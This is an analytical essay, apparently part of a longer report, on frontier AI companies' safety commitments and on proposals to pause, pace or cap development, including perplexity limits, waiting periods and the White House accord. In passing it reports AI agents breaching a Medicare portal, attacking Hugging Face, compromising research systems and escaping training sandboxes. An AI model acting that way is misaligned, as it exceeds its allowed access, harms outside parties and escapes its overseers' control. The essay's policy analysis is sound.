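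Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. For the assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). These arrangements have not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic's reasoning in public. They would matter most for a very damaging finding, and if a company vetoed one, the public might never know it existed.

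In 2024 Anthropic also reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked standard techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, though it considered the risk minimal. In October 2026 it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met a goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system that it judged better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program at finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The revised policy also requires a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good.

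Much of this evidence concerns Anthropic because it publishes more and lets outsiders see more. A company with fewer known lapses is not necessarily safer, since it may have others that nobody has looked for.

### What came out late, and who left

A company can fail to keep a promise without knowing it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The gap led it to revise its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Its framework relies on such classifiers to guard against that risk, so its protection during those months was probably weaker than it believed.

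OpenAI has had worse delays in telling people affected by its mistakes. In June 2026 one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A promise to stop when something goes wrong is of limited use to outsiders when they are told that late. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

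Two resignations in 2026 drew attention to conduct that outsiders can't see. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic responded by touting its "strongest safeguards", in the words of City AM's headline. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

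People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and neither accusation proves that a particular promise was broken. But Robinson's job was to describe OpenAI's safety work to the public, so his view of it deserves more weight than a typical former employee's. OpenAI's reply would be easier to assess if the company had said when it slowed down, for how long and why.

### False reassurance or hype

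Some people distrust the developers' statements because they think the statements make a dangerous business sound responsible. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, praised Anthropic's June 2026 warning about recursive self-improvement but thought the company had understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

Others think the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful or to obtain rules that hurt competitors. 杨 reported in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因* that some observers read the same June warning as marketing. The warning appeared within days of Anthropic's confidential IPO filing. David Sacks had earlier accused the company's leaders of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, and warned that they might suppress cheaper open models.

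The best way to tell whether a company is exaggerating or falsely reassuring the public is to compare its private assessments with its public ones. It should be calmer in private if it is exaggerating, and more worried if it is offering false reassurance. This comparison is rarely possible, but Brinsa reported that the private version of the August risk report was less reassuring about the pace of research than the public one. That supports the suspicion of false reassurance, at least for that report, because a company trying to impress investors would have published the more dramatic assessment.

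The rules Anthropic asks for are also evidence about its motives. If it wanted to use regulation against small competitors, it would favor requirements that only a rich company could afford. Its policy instead recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. This doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a large company that gives its models away would get no exemption, and strict rules could hurt that company more than Anthropic.

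Decisions to withhold models are harder to interpret. Anthropic said in August that it would not release an internal model that seemed stronger than Mythos, though it was not slowing development broadly (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In November it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A company that holds back a product gives up revenue, which is some evidence that it believes its warnings. But holding back a product can also make it seem more impressive, and the company can still use the model for its own research.

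*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ever ceased to believe in safe AI. The promise has no test or threshold. Its only condition is what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders can't observe.

Outsiders could observe more if they had the companies' internal documents. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that legislators should want to see METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. Investigators could compare what executives told their board about a model with what they told the public in the same month, and the forecasts behind the November 10 decision with what later models did. If companies regularly told their boards about dangers they played down in public, their public statements would be falsely reassuring. If they told their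 boards that the public warnings were overblown, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

Both suspicions can be right at once. A company might exaggerate how powerful its future systems will be and understate how poorly it can control them, since investors would welcome powerful systems but worry about poor control. To detect this, investigators would have to check the claims about capability and safety separately.

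## Proposals to pause, pace or cap development

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because careless rivals might carry on without it. By the end of the year, it and OpenAI were both asking for limits that would apply to their rivals too. Such limits can take three forms:

- A pause halts the training of frontier models.
- Pacing slows progress but lets it continue.
- A cap forbids developers to go beyond a certain level of capability until they have shown that their safeguards are good enough.

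In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes AI safety worker Daniel Eth, who uses driving to explain the difference between pausing and pacing AI development. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off.

A pause, a slower pace and a cap can all produce the same delay. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some scale of capability, scores rise by 10 points a month, and models become dangerous at 160. With no limits, developers reach 160 in 6 months. A six-month pause starting today extends that to 12 months, and so does halving the pace. A cap at 150 also extends it to 12 months if developers who reach the cap take six months to show that their safeguards work before continuing.

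But the three proposals give researchers different models to study in the extra time. During the pause they have a model at 100, which may behave very differently from one at 160. Under the cap they have a model at 150, from which they should learn more. However, if the true danger level is 145, that model is already past it. Pacing gives them two months with each model instead of one.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

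In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because nobody had a good answer for how developers would use the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to produce failures such as deception or hacking, so alignment researchers could hardly study those failures.

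By September 2026 the models were producing such failures. Amodei believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and used it to work on alignment. He was also more worried than before, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

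This argument is good for experiments on models but less convincing for institutions. Amodei also wants more time for public deliberation, and legislatures could have used that time in 2023 too. When employees of the AI companies called for preparations in July 2026, they complained that the world still had no technical or governance tools for slowing the whole frontier. People could have started building some of those tools, such as ways to verify what a data center is doing, before AI agents were any good. Slowing down in 2023 might therefore have made it easier to slow down later, even if it did little for alignment.

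### The staff letter and the calls for voluntary slowdowns

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on July 28. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier".

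*Pacing the Frontier* calls for the ability to slow AI development, not for a slowdown. Its signatories could therefore include both people who wanted to stop that week and people who thought stopping might be necessary in 2030. This helps explain why people competing to build advanced AI signed it, among them Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, along with people who fear that competition. Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the statement that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

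Critics called the letter hype or an attempt at regulatory capture. O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew on the list was sincere, and that the accusations were probably partly rooted in fear. His word is some evidence of sincerity, since he knows some of the signatories. But when he attributes the accusations to fear, he is guessing at the critics' motives, and he objects when they guess at the signatories' motives. Even sincere employees can ask for a policy that happens to suit their employers.

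Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gave a more useful analysis of the letter. They identified three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They considered the first two plausible but uncertain, noting, for instance, that an independent index of AI capabilities had shown no recent speedup as of August. They concluded that the government should prepare for pacing now with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be small, such as requiring companies to disclose how far they have automated their research.

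Pachocki went further than the letter in his essay of September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026), he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards. He also wants regulators to make companies publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Companies can slow down voluntarily at once, without a treaty or a new law, but the letter's signatories had just explained that they don't because whoever slows down first loses ground.

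Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that Altman had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with other developers. Agreement was evidently hard to reach. Weeks later Altman was still explaining to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon get a "reality check" about the difficulty of pacing.

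### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei set out a plan of three steps in September and said that they need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
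3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

The first step has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. It comes first because a promise to go slower does little if rivals can't tell whether a company is keeping it. Anthropic committed to this step alone. The second step needs government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

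Amodei had already asked in June for mandatory tests of models for risks from hacking, biology, loss of control and automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In November Amodei expanded this into five principles for legislation. Lifland quotes the details:

1. Risk assessments. A company would assess a new frontier model whenever it began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
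2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators. The access that Anthropic now grants voluntarily would become compulsory for all frontier developers.
4. A speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones.
5. Pacing the frontier. Here Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

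The fifth principle is a cap by the definitions above, although Amodei calls it pacing. He would also let the government block internal training and use, as well as public releases, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. That power would have covered the agents running inside OpenAI that attacked Hugging Face.

The speed limit is the most original of the five. At present, a company that finishes a better model on March 1 can start using it that afternoon to build the next one. With a 60-day wait, the company would have to use the older model for that work until April 30, which would slow the loop of AI improving AI. Meanwhile, it could still sell the new model, study its alignment or have it repair insecure software. However, the rule would depend heavily on what counts as "significantly" more capable, because a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small upgrades.

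Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions. They count somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company seeking convenient rules would normally want one national law and a shield from liability.

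### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On November 30, the day Amodei published the five principles, Altman and Brockman proposed limits of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider AI development from commercial, national security and human points of view. Commercially, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Countries want the most capable systems for their security. But from the human point of view, people have to keep control over their own future, and Altman and Brockman think this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes compared with people.

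They propose a cap that moves upwards, based on two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

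Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. This commitment is stronger than anything in OpenAI's 2025 statement, but it is hard to apply because, as Constantin points out, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

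*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the industry goes on to set specific numbers, since somebody has to propose a principle before anyone can negotiate a figure. But the phrase "relative to people" could allow the limit to keep rising. If human abilities include what people can do with AI's help, each better model raises those abilities and, with them, the limit on the next model.

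### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier. (The search engine called Perplexity has nothing to do with it.) In the first and longest stage of training, known as pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity is a measure of how well it predicts text that it hasn't seen before:

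perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.25 every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability is 0.5 every time, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

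Bad misses raise perplexity heavily. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, although the ordinary average of the probabilities is about 0.31. To score well, a model has to predict routine tokens correctly and avoid giving very low probabilities to the other correct tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that the many other techniques developers use mostly harness what this pretraining has produced. Being able to follow a proof, for example, helps a model predict its last line.

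KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures perplexity on a set of its internal source code and reports the logarithm. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives several of the scores. The second and third columns below convert these scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
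|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities, still to come |

After the conversion, the differences between models are small. The typical probability rose only from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for an OpenAI model that makes mathematical discoveries. A regulator would have to decide whether to accept 49% but not 51%.

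### Whether perplexity can measure danger

Perplexity has advantages over other measures regulators could use. It reflects efficiency improvements that let a company train a better model on the same chips, which a limit on computing power doesn't account for. A METR researcher, speaking personally, gave this as a reason to prefer perplexity to computing power alone, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Unlike a test with a maximum score, perplexity also stays informative after models have answered every question correctly.

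The main weakness of a limit on perplexity is that it covers only pretraining. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that reasoning in writing before answering doesn't lower a model's perplexity, yet such reasoning has made models much more capable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from reasoning and other later training. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, GPT-5.2 would have complied. A limit today would encourage companies to focus on later training.

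The scores are also hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If two equally good models each have a total error (the sum of −ln pᵢ) of 80 on the same page, a model that splits the page into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while one that splits it into 80 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.00 and looks much worse. Measuring error per character would fix this, but choosing a text to test on is a harder problem. Other developers can't test their models on OpenAI's private code, and if OpenAI shared it, they could train on it. An auditor could test every company's models on a secret text, but then companies would have to trust the auditor with their unreleased models.

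As an easier first step, Mowshowitz would have every company publish how its own scores change from one model to the next. This would show whether a company is speeding up, even if nobody could compare it with its rivals. OpenAI's scores changed little until late 2025 and then improved rapidly through 2026, which fits the evidence that AI progress has accelerated. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern could be an artifact of how OpenAI measured the scores. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text.

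Even with a perfect measurement, the hardest problem would remain, which is predicting which abilities appear at which scores. Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, that nobody had made such predictions. OpenAI can say in retrospect that mathematical discoveries began at about 0.76, but nobody knows at what score a model becomes able to design a virus or evade every monitor. Because the score describes a model before most of its alignment training, a carefully trained model and a recklessly trained one can also have the same perplexity.

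Perplexity is a reasonable measure of how fast one company's pretraining is improving, but it doesn't measure danger well. Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, which measure danger more directly, but Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative. Such tests can also be hard to interpret, as Anthropic found when it had difficulty deciding whether it had crossed its threshold for automated research. A regulator might use a fall in perplexity to decide when to run the slower and more expensive capability tests.

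### What the companies have done

OpenAI has paused some of its work several times, each time after an incident. The Next Web reported that on July 20 the company shut down a service used in training after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, and that part of the training of its newest models stopped for two weeks. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

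These pauses show that a leading company can stop without collapsing. They didn't delay new models for long, since OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company paused out of caution or because it was convenient. Siddiqui noted that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing one model also doesn't necessarily slow the company, since most of the computing power freed when OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August went to experiments on other models.

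In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. This wait is a short version of the speed limit that Amodei wants governments to impose.

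Amodei writes that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. They could make a promise like the 14-day wait much easier to check. An outside evaluator with an employee's access could see which model the company's engineers were using on day 10, whereas one who saw only the finished model would have to rely on the company's account. The evaluators have no power to stop anything, so their influence depends on what they are free to publish.

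The White House accord of September 29 extends part of this to the industry through four layers of oversight. If a model being tested starts probing a hospital's network, for example, the company's internal controls should detect it, an internal team should check whether the monitoring works as intended, an outside auditor should check this independently, and a board committee should make sure that the company fixes the fault. Mascellino adds that companies should also monitor for biological and chemical risks and prevent their models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.

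The board committee may be the most useful layer. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More monitoring would not have helped much if executives ignored what it found. Directors who heard the warnings directly from the people raising them might have acted, if they were willing to overrule the executives.

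The accord contains no pause, pacing or cap, so a company could satisfy all four layers while developing AI as fast as it liked. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they left open whether governments should later turn these into law. Altman has cited this part of the accord as a basis for discussing perplexity limits, so companies could come to use the meetings to negotiate over speed.

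### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks.

Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because Amodei means how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, while the forecasters mean how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so when pretraining starts, it can use whatever the researchers have discovered in the meantime and recover much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the delay, but the estimate would have to be many times too low for the delay to be months rather than days.

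Waiting periods slow development more than postponing a single training run, because the wait applies to every new model and its effect builds up. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the forecasters estimate that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, they estimate delays of about 2 months for the first and 3.5 to 5 months for the second. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

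Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks they are far too short. The main disagreement with Amodei is over how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk, while the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI's help. The few months gained from waiting periods would help if Amodei is right, but would make almost no difference if the AI Futures Project is right.

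The forecasters want to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement to slow down. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, and try to slow China too. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Others fear that enforcing one would require oppressive surveillance. Supporters reply that governments already restrict nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and that large data centers are currently no harder to control.

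Lifland also disagrees with Amodei's cap. Deciding whether a model's safeguards match its capabilities takes judgment, and the science of risk assessment is too immature for experts to agree. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. This limit would be crude, but inspectors could count chips without deciding whether a model is safe. The same objection applies to OpenAI's second principle, which requires developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards without specifying who decides what is sufficient.

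Mowshowitz doubts Amodei's overall view of the problem. He calls it an "operational excellence" theory, in which risks become acceptable if companies do their jobs very well and are moderately cautious. He grants that this mostly works for today's systems, setting aside economic and social effects. But he thinks Amodei asserts that it will work for superintelligence without arguing for it.

Mowshowitz is also skeptical of the "Race to the Top", Amodei's hope that rivals will copy Anthropic's good practices. As evidence, Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but notes that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic also pulls its rivals along in the race for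 capabilities, and that its own safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that setting an example works to some extent from second place, though less well, which weakens the case for staying in front.

### China and the size of the lead

If only American companies slow down, they use up whatever lead they have over China. A one-year lead would give them one year to work on safety, which might be enough if Amodei's estimate is right, but not if alignment takes ten years. Lifland therefore considers an agreement with China probably necessary and criticizes Amodei for mentioning international coordination so little.

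Amodei would seek a safety agreement with China while still restricting China's access to advanced chips. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He also supports three chip bills that Amodei endorses. But seeking an agreement conflicts with restricting chips, because China has less reason to trust an agreement with a country that is trying to keep it behind. The AI Futures Project hopes that an American pause would show that the United States is serious, though China could also treat it as a chance to catch up.

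Fist and Khan want to extend the American lead to buy time for managing automated research. A reader objected that this seems to require the fast frontier research that pacing is meant to restrain. Tighter chip controls could extend the lead without faster American research, but they would not make either side's AI safer. All of this would be easier if each country could verify what the other was doing, and the staff letter's signatories wanted governments to develop the technology for that, among other things.

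### The cost of slowing down

Amodei's concern about delay is personal, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI can cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, slowing it down means some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

The benefits lost to a slowdown depend on what governments slow. Fist and Khan would restrict only the kinds of automated AI research that carry severe risks, and would encourage companies to move people and computing power to safety, defenses such as fixing insecure software, spreading existing AI through the economy, and building specialized tools like AlphaFold. They argue that this might bring the benefits of AI to more people than if the industry focused on improving its own models. Hospitals, for instance, are far from using everything current models can do.

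Companies might not move their resources this way. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power went to more AI experiments rather than to hospitals. Fist and Khan recognize that companies would need incentives, and a government would have to make them strong enough to compete with the rewards of building a better model. A narrow restriction would also have wider effects if the research it forbids would have produced the next medical breakthrough.

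Pausing releases can also increase a developer's power relative to the public. Fist and Khan worry that faster progress would turn the usual lag between internal use and public release into a large difference in power. Anthropic's decision to stop releasing new frontier models for now widens that difference if the company keeps using them itself. The 14-day wait narrows it slightly because it restricts the company's own use.

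Refusing to prepare could also do harm. Fist and Khan expect that if a serious accident happened before governments had a precise way to slow AI research, frightened politicians would adopt blunt measures. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centers, which would hold back medical and commercial uses of AI along with the dangerous research.
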